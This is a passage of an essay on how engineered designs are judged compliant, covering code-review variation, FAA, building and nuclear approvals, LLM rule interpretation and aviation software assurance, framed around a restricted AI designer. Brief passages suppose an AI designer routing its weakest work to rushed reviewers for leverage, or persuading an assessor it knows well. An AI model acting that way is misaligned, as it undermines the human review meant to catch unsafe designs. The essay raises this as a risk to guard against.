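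A designer can sometimes ask the official how they will use these powers instead of predicting it. Some offices also publish their interpretations, which turns part of the second layer of regulatory knowledge into text that a restricted designer can read. The designer has to predict when the answer would come too late or the office will not commit itself before seeing a full application.

### One set of plans in thirteen jurisdictions

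The AutoCodes project gives some idea of how much officials differ. Fiatech, an industry technology consortium, ran it with the International Code Council. The first phase began in 2011, according to Soliman-Junior, Formoso and Tzortzopoulos in *A semantic-based framework for automated rule checking in healthcare construction projects*. The organisers wanted to compare software with human reviewers, so they first needed to know what the reviewers would find.

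The organisers sent the same 137 plan sheets for a large Target store to code officials in 13 jurisdictions, and limited the review to access and egress, where the criteria are fairly objective. ENR's *Making the Case for Automated BIM Review* reports that one jurisdiction flagged a single issue, another flagged 43, and the rest fell in between. The variation surprised the organisers so much that they scaled back the first phase, dropping several planned rounds of adjustments to the rules.

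The offices must have differed systematically, because careful reviewers who simply missed different things would be very unlikely to produce this spread. If the plans contained 100 faults and each reviewer had an independent 20% chance of noticing any one of them, most reviewers would flag between 12 and 28, and a count of 1 or 43 would be extraordinarily rare. The offices may have had different local laws, interpreted the same words differently, checked different things, or counted differently, since one office could write a single comment about a fault that another notes separately on ten sheets.

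Some of these differences are legitimate. A city may have amended its code, or its official may have adopted a reasonable interpretation that a neighbour rejects. Others may be errors, such as overlooking a blocked exit. The trial's results do not show which differences were errors, because the organisers did not really know what each jurisdiction had checked, as Bill Gould, a member of the project committee, told ENR.

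A follow-up could have collected every issue that any office raised and asked all 13 whether it broke their own rules. If an office agreed that an issue it had not raised broke its rules, its reviewer had missed it. If the office disagreed and could point to a local amendment or a settled interpretation, that would be evidence of law or discretion. Sending the same plans to two reviewers in one office would also help, because both would be applying the same local law. Target had complained of erratic reviews even within single jurisdictions, which suggests that at least some of the variation comes from neither local law nor consistent local policy. Its complaint is not a measurement, though, and the company wanted faster approvals.

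"Compliant" still has meaning when officials disagree about a design, but it can mean either that the design satisfies the best reading of the code or that the reviewing authority accepts it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a game with an official scorer. The scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. Building officials are in a similar position, except that a board or a court can sometimes overrule them.

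A designer that knew nothing about local officials might try to satisfy the strictest reading it could find anywhere. This would cost more and wouldn't always work, since the first phase of AutoCodes also found requirements that contradicted each other from one jurisdiction to another. The designer would at least need to know where the building will stand and what the local authority has published. If two reviewers in the same office disagree, it would also need to know which one will get the plans, and that is close to the kind of knowledge a restricted designer is supposed to lack.

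Reducing discretion might make results more consistent. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (Gautam, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of five apartment buildings in Melbourne, where planners had relied on discretion, with five in Sydney, where the policy was more prescriptive. The comparison suggested that measurable standards were more likely to produce consistent storage, daylight and use of space. Ten buildings in two cities are not much evidence, and people want more from a code than consistency. The warehouse owner, for example, would be worse off if no official could allow the 43-inch stair.

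Software would also make reviews more consistent, since a program running the same rules gives the same answer in all 13 places. The second phase of AutoCodes, which began in 2013, showed that automated checking was feasible. But whoever writes the common rules has to choose among the interpretations, so much of the discretion moves from 13 local offices to one group of authors.

### AI in the permit office

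Some American cities, including Denver and Honolulu, use AI in plan review as of 2026. Los Angeles adopted similar software to help people rebuild after the fires of January 2025. These tools generally check an applicant's drawings for missing information and possible code violations. The applicant can then correct the plans before a reviewer sees them, or the reviewer can use the results as a starting point. The building official still decides whether to issue the permit.

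Most public claims about these tools concern speed and come from the cities, the vendors or their supporters. Backers of the Los Angeles scheme, for example, predicted that reviews lasting weeks or months would take hours or days. But a fast review can still miss a blocked exit. There appears to be no public, independent measurement of how many violations the tools find or how many they wrongly report.

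Such a measurement would need a set of plans with known faults, and AutoCodes shows why such a set is hard to get. If a tool flags 20 issues on plans where one office would flag 1 and another 43, its accuracy depends on whose answer counts as correct. A city could have two experienced reviewers mark the same plans separately and settle their disagreements before they look at the software's list.

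The order matters in daily use too. Suppose the software catches 90% of violations and a reviewer working alone catches 70%. If they miss things independently, only 3% of violations get past both. If the reviewer only checks the items on the software's list, 10% get through, more than three times as many.

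## Designs that no existing code covers

Some designs have no rule for a compliance checker to check against. Most regulators have a legal procedure for deciding whether such a design is as safe as one that follows the existing rules. The alternative is to refuse the design until someone writes a rule, which might take a decade. For such a design, a restricted designer has either no text to work from or one about a different kind of machine.

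### How aviation regulators fill a gap

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. It first has to settle the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. The FAA can adjust this list in several ways.

If a conventional aircraft has a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that feature on that model. In 2007 it wrote them for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. In January 2013 the batteries failed on two 787s, and the FAA grounded the US 787 fleet. The failures show that regulators can write rules for a new hazard before anyone fully understands it.

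A design may also not comply with the wording of a rule but compensate in another way. The FAA can then find that the design provides an equivalent level of safety. For example, its rules for airliners require exit signs with red letters on a white background, but it has accepted green signs showing a running figure.

An issue paper records a difficult point in a project, along with the applicant's proposal and the FAA's position. Issue papers often contain commercial secrets, so the FAA does not normally publish them.

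When an aircraft fits no existing category, the FAA can define a special class for it, choosing the existing requirements that suit the aircraft and adding criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety.

### An electric air taxi

Joby Aviation's JAS4-1 carries a pilot and four passengers. Its six electric propellers tilt, so it takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. The FAA classifies it as powered-lift, a category for which it has no general airworthiness standards.

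Joby applied for a type certificate for its eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, in November 2018. It signed a certification basis in May 2020 under Part 23, the rules for small aeroplanes, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases First eVTOL Certification Basis For Comment*. In spring 2022 the FAA decided to treat eVTOLs as a special class instead. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes that each model then needed its own criteria, and that a government audit later described conflict within the FAA over how to certify the aircraft.

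The FAA published its proposal for Joby in November 2022, and 46 commenters responded. The final version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), took effect in April 2024. Many of the changes concerned terms that no longer fitted the aircraft. Older rules deal with a "loss of thrust", which usually means that an engine has stopped. On the JAS4-1, a fault could also produce too much thrust or leave a propeller pointing the wrong way. The FAA therefore wrote a new requirement about a "critical change of thrust", which covers both amount and direction.

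Other changes made the criteria more specific. The proposal required the aircraft to be able to land safely in wind, and commenters asked how much. The final criteria require it to cope with at least 17 knots from any direction, in line with the helicopter rules. The FAA also added an optional higher performance level, which requires the aircraft to be able to continue to its destination or an alternate landing site after any failure that is not extremely improbable.

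Several commenters wanted the FAA to adopt the European regulator's requirements for vertical take-off aircraft instead of its own. The FAA refused, although its two performance levels resemble the European ones. The physics is the same in the United States and Europe, so a designer could not have worked out from physics alone which requirements would apply.

The criteria state what the aircraft must do, but mostly leave open how Joby should prove that it does. The FAA has to accept a means of compliance through issue papers, because it has not yet accepted any industry standards for powered-lift aircraft.

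Joby still has no type certificate. Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* reports that, by Joby's own count, the company and the FAA had completed 83% and 78% of their respective shares of the fourth of five certification stages by 30 October 2026. At the end of February, Barchart put the figures at 80% and 73% in *As Joby Aviation Approaches FAA Certification, Should You Buy the eVTOL Stock*, and expected FAA pilots to start their evaluation flights in 2026. In mid-November, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Joby expected pilot training for the FAA and more company flight tests first, in the first half of 2027. Joby now hopes to carry its first American passengers in 2027 and has announced no date for the certificate. Its rival Archer may fly demonstrations from runways, but has yet to complete a piloted transition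 from vertical to wingborne flight.

### A tall timber building

Building officials have a simpler procedure under the International Building Code, whose alternative-materials clause lets them accept equivalent materials and methods. They judge equivalence by strength, fire resistance, durability and safety, and the design must also meet the code's intent. If the evidence is insufficient, they can require tests at the applicant's expense. Officials who lack the expertise to judge the results can have independent engineers review the design. The 2024 edition explicitly lets officials require a peer review report from a reviewer they have approved.

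Framework, a 12-storey timber building planned for Portland, Oregon, went through this kind of process. American codes at the time generally limited heavy-timber buildings to about six storeys. Framework's designers wanted to use cross-laminated timber, which is thick panels made of layers of boards glued at right angles to each other, and walls that would rock in an earthquake and then pull themselves upright. The team tested beams, panels and connections for fire resistance and strength, and outside engineers reviewed the earthquake design. Framework got its building permit in June 2017, but its developers shelved it a year later because of rising costs and trouble with funding.

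The general rule came from a committee on tall wood buildings that the International Code Council set up in December 2015. In 2017 a federal laboratory in Maryland ran five full-scale fire tests for the committee in furnished timber apartments. Some apartments had plasterboard over all the timber and others had exposed timber, and in one test the sprinklers came on late. Fire research in these years also found that some glues softened in the heat, so charred layers fell off and fresh wood fed the fire. Manufacturers' standards now require glues that pass a test for this.

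Oregon allowed tall timber buildings statewide in August 2018, and the 2021 International Building Code added three construction types for them. Offices can be up to 18 storeys and 270 feet high if plasterboard or a similar material covers all the timber, but only nine storeys and 85 feet if the timber is fully exposed. Ascent, a 25-storey tower that opened in Milwaukee in 2022, is 284 feet high, so a building like it would still need its own approval under the new rules.

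### Replacing exemptions with a general framework

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been trying to rely less on case-by-case decisions. POWER magazine's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule* reports that the NRC licensed 92 of the country's operating reactors under its Part 50 rules, which require a construction permit and later an operating licence. The newer Part 52 rules combine the two. Both sets of rules developed around large water-cooled reactors, so a reactor that uses molten salt or liquid sodium may need exemptions from rules about equipment it does not have. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions inefficient, unclear and "not predictable", according to POWER magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

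On 25 March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a voluntary third licensing route for any reactor technology. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applicants propose their own measures of risk and show that their design meets them. Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each chain of failures would occur and how much harm it would do, becomes central to the application instead of just supporting it.

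The framework is still changing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting much of Parts 50 and 52 as well, and aimed to send its commissioners a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. In October it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse data from military and Department of Energy demonstration reactors, though ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that they must still identify how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration. Guidance for designs those departments have already authorised took effect on 23 November. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) adds that the NRC also narrowed the role of its independent safety committee that month.

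Part 53 gives applicants more freedom but requires more judgment from reviewers, some of whom are new. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes an NRC commissioner's warning in May that the agency was losing its most senior and experienced people. A designer that had learned what the old reviewers would accept might have to learn what the new ones will accept.

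### The hazard, the purpose and what officials accept

When a rule does not fit a design, the designer can reason about the hazard the rule was meant to reduce, its stated purpose, and what today's officials will accept. These can differ widely, as the requirement that small aeroplanes be able to glide shows.

The hazard is that an aircraft without thrust hits the ground too fast, perhaps somewhere nobody chose. This is mostly physics. If an air taxi hovering 30 metres up lost all its lift, and we ignore air resistance, it would land at

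$$v=\sqrt{2gh}=\sqrt{2\times 9.81\times 30}\approx 24\text{ m/s}$$

or about 87 km/h, two and a half seconds later. Its wings would not help, because they need forward speed. A restricted designer could work this out and then consider extra motors, separate batteries or energy-absorbing seats. It would need to know how hard an impact a human body can survive, but that is a fact about bodies, not about officials.

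The purpose of a rule can be written down. FAA staff explained that gliding in aeroplanes and autorotation in helicopters (descending on freely spinning rotors) both keep the aircraft's speed down while still letting it steer to an emergency landing. The criteria for Joby therefore require a "controlled emergency landing" without requiring either method. A designer can use this explanation without knowing who wrote it, just as they could use Canada's published intent statements.

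A designer might calculate that the aircraft would lose all thrust less than once in a billion flight hours, and offer this calculation in place of a demonstrated landing without power. When commenters asked about using such analyses, the FAA answered that the requirement also covers cockpit mistakes, running out of energy and poor maintenance, which a low failure rate for parts doesn't address. But it said that accepting any particular means of compliance was outside the scope of the criteria. Whether the FAA accepts the calculation therefore depends on the engineers who review the project and what they have accepted before, so predicting the outcome requires understanding how those engineers make decisions.

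Timber can be separated in the same way. A thick column chars from the outside, and the American design standard for wood gives an effective depth of lost wood, in inches, after *t* hours of fire:

$$a = 1.2\times 1.5\times t^{0.813}$$

After two hours of fire, about 3.2 inches of wood on each exposed face would be unsound. A 16-inch square column burning on all four sides would keep a sound core about 9.7 inches across, or 37% of its original area, and an engineer can calculate whether that core will hold up the building. The code's intent is that the structure should stand while people escape and firefighters work. But the designer can't work out from that intent or the calculation how many test columns a Portland official will want to see burned.

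As with a building permit, an applicant can ask the FAA what it will require instead of predicting it, and an issue paper records the answer. But the FAA can change its answer, as Joby found when it lost its signed certification basis two years later. Joby's staff presumably knew a great deal about the FAA, so institutional knowledge doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either.

### When purposes conflict or are missing

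The claim that purposes can come as text is weaker when there are two purposes. One commenter noted that air taxis will fly over crowded cities and asked the FAA to protect people on the ground as well as those on board. The FAA replied that preventing serious injury to occupants inherently gives some protection to everyone else. This is often true, since a slower landing is better for both groups. But suppose a failing aircraft can reach either a soft lawn full of people or an empty car park where the landing would be harder. The designer can use physics to estimate the likely injuries in each case, but the stated purpose doesn't rank them. A regulator could publish a ranking for the designer to follow. Until then, the designer has to ask officials, predict what they would choose, or choose for itself.

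Radiation protection has a similar problem. The draft of Part 53 required operators to keep the public's doses from radioactive releases "as low as is reasonably achievable", a phrase that calls for balancing safety against cost without specifying how. K&L Gates report that the final rule dropped the term and relied on the NRC's general radiation standards, after a 2025 executive order told the agency to reconsider the idea. In the same order, the president questioned the assumption that even the smallest dose carries some risk. Scientists have argued about that assumption for decades, so the hazard itself is uncertain. This uncertainty is about biology, so a better model of the commissioners would not resolve it.

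In other cases, the code doesn't state the purpose of a limit. Fully covered timber buildings are limited to 270 feet and 18 storeys, exactly one and a half times the 180 feet and 12 storeys allowed for the next type down. Fire behaves no differently at 271 feet than at 270. The designer can infer the general hazard, since taller buildings take longer to evacuate and are harder to fight fires in, but it can't derive the number. It can comply without knowing the reason for the number, but if it wants to exceed the limit, it needs to know which considerations the official thinks the number represents.

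A stated purpose can therefore replace a model of the people who wrote the rule, but only if they stated it clearly and ranked it against their other purposes. Otherwise, a designer that reconstructs the purpose has to reason about what those people wanted. This counts as a human model as defined here, though a model of a committee that finished its work long ago is probably less useful for manipulation than a model of the official who will review the design next month.

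### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether to read a rule by its words or by its purpose. In a 1958 *Harvard Law Review* essay, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. A judge can apply the rule as it stands to cases in the core, but the wording doesn't settle cases in the penumbra, so there the judge has to consider what the law ought to be.

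Lon Fuller replied in the same volume that even the core depends on purpose. In his first example, local patriots want to mount a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should exclude it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another settles down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the rule applies only to the first man, which is probably the reverse of what its drafters intended.

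Defenders of reading by words reasonably answer that a rule lets people know where they stand and limits the power of whoever applies it. If officials may set the words aside whenever they think the purpose calls for a different result, they are deciding each case themselves. Frederick Schauer, a later legal philosopher, argued that having rules at all means accepting that they will sometimes give bad answers in particular cases. Many American judges take a related view. As *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes, they start from the "ordinary meaning" of a legal text, as members of the public would understand it.

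Engineering law partly compromises between a rule's wording and its purpose. Designers must follow the wording by default, but procedures such as the alternative-materials clause let an official approve a departure that serves the purpose. A tall timber frame is like Fuller's truck: it clearly breaks a rule against combustible structures, but its designers argue that it does no harm. The clause leaves that decision to the official, so even a designer who is right about the purpose needs permission.

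### How language models read rules

Researchers have tested whether language models respond to purpose as people do. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, ran five experiments on 13 models, some of which they added in an August 2026 revision. The first compared four models with 115 people recruited online. Everyone read short stories about four rules, including a ban on vehicles in a park, and rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken the rule. The stories varied the words and the purpose separately, as in these cases about a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbance:

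| | Defeats the purpose | Respects the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the words** | An unruly pet dog | A well-trained guide dog |
| **Keeps to the words** | A naughty pet monkey | A dinner with colleagues |

In engineering terms, the guide dog is a design with an equivalent level of safety, and the monkey is a design that complies with the code but is dangerous.

Both a rule's wording and its purpose affected the judgements of people and of every model. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also wrote matching stories after the models' training data ended. In the new stories, breaking a rule's wording raised the models' ratings by roughly 2.6 to 3.5 points, and defeating its purpose raised them by 2.4 to 3.2. People gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories than in the old ones, which the researchers hadn't expected, and the models shifted in the same direction.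 In a second experiment with newer, smaller models, the median correlation with people's average ratings was about 0.91 across different instructions and answer scales.

High correlations can still hide important errors. In a third experiment, which used yes-or-no answers, the researchers told Claude 3 Opus to reflect before answering. It judged that the rule had been broken in 98% of cases like the guide dog and only 24% of cases like the monkey. A reviewer who judged this way would reject nearly every safe alternative and let most of the dangerous loopholes through. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more balanced, at 70% and 49%. Both models are now old, but a final experiment that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found that a rule's wording and purpose both still affected judgements. Extra reasoning changed most models' judgements very little.

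These results support the idea that a designer can take a purpose from text, because the stories stated each rule's purpose. They do not show that a model can infer an unstated purpose or choose between two conflicting ones. The comparison was also with members of the public, and a fire marshal might judge differently.

Experiments with judges have produced less favorable results. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied both the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The model's decisions followed precedent and were unaffected by sympathy, while the reverse was true of professional judges in the same experiment. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice, while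 the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

This does not contradict Nunes and colleagues, since sympathy for a defendant isn't the purpose of a rule. But when Katz and Zamir asked models to predict what judges would decide, instead of deciding the cases themselves, the models became only somewhat less rigid. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a possible reason from Posner, that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. If so, a model could be good at reading stated purposes and still poor at predicting officials, and a restricted designer should have roughly that combination of abilities. Katz and Zamir tested models from 2024 and 2025, though, and later ones may predict better.

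The number of rules a model reads at once can also affect how strictly it applies each one. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' verdicts on a rule read alone with their verdicts on the same rule read in a full set of 57. Depending on the model, verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount for between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. The rules govern how AI systems should behave, and many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as "Be warm", so the effect may be smaller for a rule about stair width. But a building code has far more than 57 provisions, and an AI designer that reads them all at once might apply some less strictly than if it had read each one alone.

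## Software safety standards that regulate the developer

Rules on stair widths, heat limits and landings apply to a finished product, while safety standards for software mostly regulate the developer. They specify what a company must plan, review, test and record while it writes a program, and sometimes which employees may report to which manager. An aviation regulator would not approve even a flawless flight-control program if the company submitted nothing else.

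### The testing limit

An airliner's designers must show that any failure that could destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. Its chance of running for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 99% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of completing it:

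$$e^{-10^{-9}T}=0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{\ln 100}{10^{-9}}\approx 4.6\times 10^{9}\text{ hours}$$

The test would take about 525,000 years on one computer, or 525 years on a thousand. The world's airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so even if they all ran the same program, the test would take decades. A single failure would invalidate the test. Fixing the fault would produce a different program, which would have to be tested from the beginning.

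*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, examines whether a company could avoid long tests by extrapolating how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. For a system that takes ten inputs a second, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight means about 3 failures per quadrillion inputs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing is practical for systems much slower than flight controls. A program that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years.

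Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that critical software often has to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. They also showed that if a program has run for $t$ hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is only about one half.

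Since testing can't supply enough evidence, regulators also look at how the developer made the software. The mathematics shows that they need evidence besides testing, but not that a good process is enough.

### From hazard to objectives

RTCA, an American standards body, published the main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. The text is not free, and the research for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) required joining RTCA to read it.

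Engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is a result such as "high-level requirements are verifiable", and the developer can usually choose how to achieve it. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it.

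| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence (Ansys) | With independence (Rapita Systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the same totals for levels A to D. The independence counts come from Ansys's *What is DO-178C?* and a page from Rapita Systems. Both companies sell tools for this work, and their counts differ by three at every level from A to D, probably because they classify one group of objectives differently. The most likely group is the three objectives on dealing with the certification authority, which apply at all four levels. In Ansys's count, the objectives that require independence at levels C and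 D concern quality assurance, so a programmer may test their own code at those levels.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. It expects a developer who uses the standard to satisfy every objective for the software's level and produce all the associated records. Doing so for level A does not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because the standard does not convert levels into failure rates.

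### One requirement from text to record

A simplified, hypothetical requirement for a collision warning is "Warn the crew when another aircraft is less than 25 seconds away and less than 600 feet above or below, or when a controller has sent a conflict alert."

A reviewer checks this sentence first. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven objectives for this stage, including whether the requirement is accurate, verifiable, compatible with the computer that will run it, and traceable to a requirement for the whole system. The reviewer might ask what should happen when the height reading is missing. After revising the sentence, the developer writes a low-level requirement that fixes details such as units and how often to update the readings. A programmer then turns it into a line of code:

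`warn = (time < 25 && gap < 600) || alert`

Each item refers to the one above it, so an auditor can trace the code back to the sentence that justifies it. *DesCert* (2022) presents the same chain as a series of claims, from the validity of the requirements down to tests of the object code, the version the computer runs.

The tests come from the requirements. At level A, the developer must also show that they achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means that each condition changes the outcome by itself in at least one pair of tests. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

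| Test | Under 25 seconds | Under 600 feet | Alert | Expected warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in time, tests 1 and 3 only in height, and tests 3 and 4 only in the alert. Level B requires only that the whole expression be true in at least one test and false in at least one other, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough. Level C requires only that the tests run every statement.

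Tests that achieve full coverage can still miss an error. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes `time < 25 && (gap < 600 || alert)`. All four tests still pass and fully cover the wrong code. But this program ignores the controller's alert unless its own sensors have detected an aircraft nearby, and the alert probably matters most when they haven't. Changing test 4 to "no, yes, yes" would expose the error and still meet the coverage rule.

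The code review gives the developer another chance to find the error. The review record names the reviewer and the versions of the requirement and the code, lists any problems, and explains how the developer resolved them. At level A, the reviewer must be someone other than the programmer, because the programmer is likely to read the brackets as intended rather than as written. None of this helps much if the requirement itself is wrong. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, but it largely did what its requirements specified.

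### Identical code in different organisations

Standards in other industries also regulate who checks the developer's work. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels, and at the highest, level 4, an independent organisation must assess the work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

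ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. For the highest grade, the person who assesses safety must come from outside the department that develops the product, with separate management, resources and authority over its release.

The European railway standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, assigns named roles. At its highest safety levels, the people who write the software must not also test or verify it. The validator, who judges whether the software is fit for its intended use, must not report to the project manager.

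Suppose two companies deliver byte-for-byte identical collision warning programs for a level A system. At the first company, a second engineer reviewed the code and someone kept the records. At the second, one gifted engineer wrote and tested everything alone. Only the first program can comply with DO-178C. At level D, the second might also comply if the company kept the required records and had someone independent do the quality assurance.

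IEC 61508 may require a more independent assessor at its middle safety integrity levels if the company has little experience with similar designs.

The two copies will fail equally often. The difference in process affects only how confident a regulator can reasonably be about the failure rate. The second company could hire outsiders to review the program now, but it can't produce honest records of reviews that never took place. A restricted designer has the same problem, because even if it wrote a perfect program, the program would not comply until an organisation had done the required work around it.

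### What the designer must know about the company

Much of this work follows a formal scheme that a program can check. For every item $i$ that needs independent verification:

$$\text{author}(i)\neq\text{verifier}(i)$$

The railway rule about the validator requires a similar check on the organization chart. The designer could represent staff as "person 7" and "person 12" and know nothing else about them. It would have to plan its output around the scheme, for example by linking every function to its requirement, but it would not need a model of humans.

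EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes drone makers and start-ups struggling to turn DO-178C's formal objectives into concrete engineering work because they lack a background in certification. Some of what experienced firms know is therefore missing from the standard, though much of it is probably ordinary know-how that someone could write down.

A formal review scheme does not show how staff behave under pressure. A reviewer may have to check 40 files on the afternoon before a delivery, or may be reluctant to criticise a former boss. The scheme accepts the review in both cases, and the signature looks the same as on any other review. If the reviewer catches 80% of faults on a normal day but 20% on that afternoon, four times as many faults go undetected.

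A safety manager needs to know which reviewers are rushed so that they can move the deadline or find a second reviewer. ISO 26262 covers this problem by requiring companies to maintain a safety culture, and one of its examples of a poor culture is putting cost and schedule ahead of safety. But the designer can write good code without knowing which reviewers are rushed. It could use that knowledge mainly to send them its weakest work, which would give it leverage over the company. Companies could therefore reasonably give a restricted designer the formal scheme and withhold the rest.

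### Whether the process makes software safer

Airliner software has a good safety record. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued around 2011 that the standard-based approach seemed to work in practice, although nobody could fully explain why. The record is hard to interpret because there is no control group. Every airliner maker follows a standard of this kind, and also benefits from experienced engineers, backup systems, trained pilots and routine accident investigation.

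Software developed under these standards can still contain serious faults. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Investigators found that one of the aircraft's data units had sent false readings, and that the flight computers' algorithm could not handle false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The designers had not foreseen that pattern, so they had written no requirement or test for it.

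According to *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014), a proof would ideally show that software must be correct if its development satisfies the objectives. The misplaced brackets show why this is hard for any one objective to ensure. The paper leaves out how officials assess the evidence because that involves human issues, so even a successful proof would not cover their part in approval.

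*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* describes traceability between requirements and code as a proxy for safety and reliability. A developer can improve traceability without making the software safer or more reliable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that companies can sometimes measure reliability directly. Standards are unlikely to require direct measurement because it is rarely practical, so a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

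On this evidence, a careful process probably helps, but by an unknown amount. A human team usually has to read the code closely to produce a complete set of traces and review notes, so these documents are a sign that someone understood the program. They may be a much weaker sign when AI does the work, if a language model can generate them in minutes.

### Arguing for safety directly

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) proposed a different approach, which it summarised as explicit claims, evidence and expertise. The developer states exactly what the software can be relied on to do and under what conditions, then argues that the evidence supports this claim. Such an argument is usually called a safety case. British regulators have used safety cases for decades in fields such as nuclear power and offshore oil.

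For the collision warning, the top claim might be that the crew gets a warning in time to avoid any aircraft the sensors can detect. The developer would have to explain why 25 seconds is long enough, a question they could leave unexamined while completing 71 objectives. Safety cases also suit new designs, because the developer can argue from the hazard when no rule fits.

They still depend on judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert opinion to remain important and ask how far such opinion can support a claim. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a shutdown system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, the expert is wrong and the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as

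$$0.99\times 10^{-5}+0.01\times 1\approx 0.01$$

or one in a hundred. The remaining 1% of doubt accounts for almost all of this, so a stronger claim about the system would hardly help unless the expert also became more certain.

A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and missed the serious fire hazards. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that anyone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

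One advantage of a safety case for a restricted designer is that most of the argument is about sensors, timing and failures. But a safety case has to persuade an assessor, so if the designer knows the assessor well, the audit is lost again, as in the transit example. Process rules leave less room for persuasion because a second person either signed the review or didn't, but the signature is weaker evidence about the code.

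### The AI designer as a development tool

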